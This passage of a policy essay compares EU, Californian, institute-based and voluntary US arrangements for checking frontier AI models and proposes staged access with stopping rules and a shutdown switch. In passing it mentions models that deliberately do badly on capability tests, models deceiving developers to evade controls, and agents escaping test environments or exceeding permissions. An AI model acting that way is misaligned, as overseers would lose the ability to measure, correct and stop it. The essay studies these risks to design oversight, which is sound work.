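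The office can bring in independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces rules, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission appoints these experts and how providers must give the Commission technical access to a model. Six experts who can run their own tests may learn more than 60 who can only read the developer's report.

### Existing conditions on frontier developers

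Four arrangements other than sandboxes already place conditions on frontier developers or check their models. Only the first comes close to setting a measurable pass mark.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Measurable pass mark | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, with safeguards for each | Yes, but each developer sets its own | More safeguards, or no release |
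| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework with thresholds | Only if the developer chooses a numerical one | Whatever the framework provides |
| Testing by government institutes | Access to models, usually by agreement | No | None that is automatic |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None so far | No penalty |

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It shows developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act. A company may decline to sign, but Mätzler notes that it must then comply another way. Under the chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most advanced models, developers define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Developers explain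 which safeguards each tier requires, leave a margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

A developer could, hypothetically, place a model in a higher tier if it completes three of ten hacking exercises that would take an expert a week. The higher tier might require that only vetted customers use the model for security work. This rule has all five parts of a measurable criterion, but it differs from the benefits chatbot's 95 percent threshold in two ways. First, the developer sets the number, so a competitor could choose five of ten for the same risk. Second, a high score is the bad result, so a half-hearted tester or a model that deliberately does badly would make the product look safer.

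The tiers also measure capability more than alignment. A developer may include a model's propensities (how it tends to behave), but the Code does not require this in every tier. A company could therefore meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers without setting a numerical limit on how often its agents exceed their permissions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk and follow it. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. Making a developer's own thresholds enforceable is useful, but it also gives the developer a reason to write vague ones. A promise to "consider" the results of a hacking test is harder to enforce than a promise to stop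 once the model scores three out of ten.

SB 53 is stronger on risks before release. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer may fall outside both categories.

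Government institutes provide testers who do not work for the developer, which neither law guarantees. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with their makers. Their results can be very informative, as the British institute's hacking exercises with Astra were. But nobody had agreed beforehand how many attacks on outside targets would count as a failure, so the exercises produced no pass or fail result, and OpenAI remained free to release the model. An institute that insisted on a pass mark might also lose access, since companies can end a voluntary arrangement.

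In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors, but face no penalty if they miss the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines in January cover control standards and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

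An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, but without a common standard, one auditor may accept an escape rate that another would reject. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors. The January control standards could help if they contain numbers. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, which could make the standards binding.

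### Mythos Preview as a company-run trial

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a programme called Project Glasswing that resembled a sandbox without a regulator. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

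The restriction restored several assumptions that otherwise fail for frontier systems. The model had a defined purpose in the programme and a limited number of users, and defenders had some time to repair flaws before others had similar tools. The value of this time depends on how far ahead the model was. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

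A regulator would have added outside control over Anthropic's decisions. The company chose the participants, wrote the terms and decided after about two months that a model of this class was ready for the public. It tied public release to better safeguards, but no outside body had publicly agreed with it on what those safeguards had to achieve. Even public authorities depended on the company's goodwill for access, which Anthropic offered to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe. Since August, however, the AI Office has been able to demand access where necessary.

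The selection also meant that organisations outside the programme had to wait for the same help, although their software may have been just as exposed. A public authority could reserve some places for hospitals, small towns and volunteer-run software projects, which a company might overlook.

### Staged access with agreed stopping rules

Authorities can widen a trial gradually, which is the most useful part of a sandbox, without adopting the rest. The following hypothetical plan is for an agent that finds security flaws. The developer and the authority would agree on it before the first stage.

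| Stage | Who can use the agent | Condition for the next stage | What stops the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff, on computers with no outside connection | An outside team finds no way out in four weeks | Any contact with an outside address |
| 2 | 20 organisations, on their own software | No action against a forbidden target in 3,000 logged tasks | One such action |
| 3 | 2,000 vetted organisations | Hired attackers obtain forbidden help in at most 1 of 500 attempts | The monitor misses more than 10 of 100 planted violations |
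| 4 | Everyone | None | A serious incident sends the agent back to stage 3 |

Each condition concerns recorded actions, not the model's motives. If the tasks in the second stage are varied enough, completing 3,000 without a violation rules out violation rates above about 0.1 percent. That would be a poor guarantee for a product with millions of users, but it is reasonable evidence for expanding from 20 organisations to 2,000. The later stages can then reveal rarer failures while the developer can still withdraw access. Safety cases would help the authority weigh what the violation counts don't measure.

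A stopping rule depends on having a way to stop the system. Tech Policy Press reports that American lawmakers have proposed an AI "kill switch", which would let a developer suspend or shut down a model in response to severe risks. The switch also needs a stopping rule, because it is of little use if the people who control it disagree during an incident about whether the situation is bad enough to use it. The plan should name the person who stops the agent and set a deadline in minutes for doing so. The developer should also practise the shutdown, since agents may be running on thousands of computers at once.

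The most practical objection is that the stages take too long. If each stage takes six weeks and a developer produces a new model every two months, the public would always use a model several versions old. The authority could let an updated version skip the waiting time if it does no worse than a fixed reference model on the tests for the second and third stages. A version with new abilities, such as access to payment systems, would start again with a small group.

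A harder objection is that one developer's caution achieves little if another releases an equally capable model to everyone. For the months that the first developer's agent is restricted, defenders lose a useful tool while attackers use the other model. This supports applying the stages to every developer whose models exceed a certain level of capability, and letting the authority shorten them when a comparable model is already public. It does not justify skipping the first stage, because a competitor's release does nothing to keep an agent inside its test environment.

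Staged access also does not suit models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The first three stages work as before, but the fourth cannot be undone once the weights are public, so the authority would have to ask for much stronger evidence before allowing it. For some capabilities, no feasible number of tests would provide that evidence.

The European Commission could give such a plan legal force without a sandbox. Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets it hold a structured dialogue with the provider of an advanced model and make binding any safety commitments the provider offers. If the Commission pursues OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, either company could offer a tested containment design, a stopping rule and an outside team to check both. The company would have a strong motive to do so, because the Commission could then declare that there are no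 grounds for further action. The company's lawyers would first have to decide whether to insist that the Act does not apply to laboratory tests.
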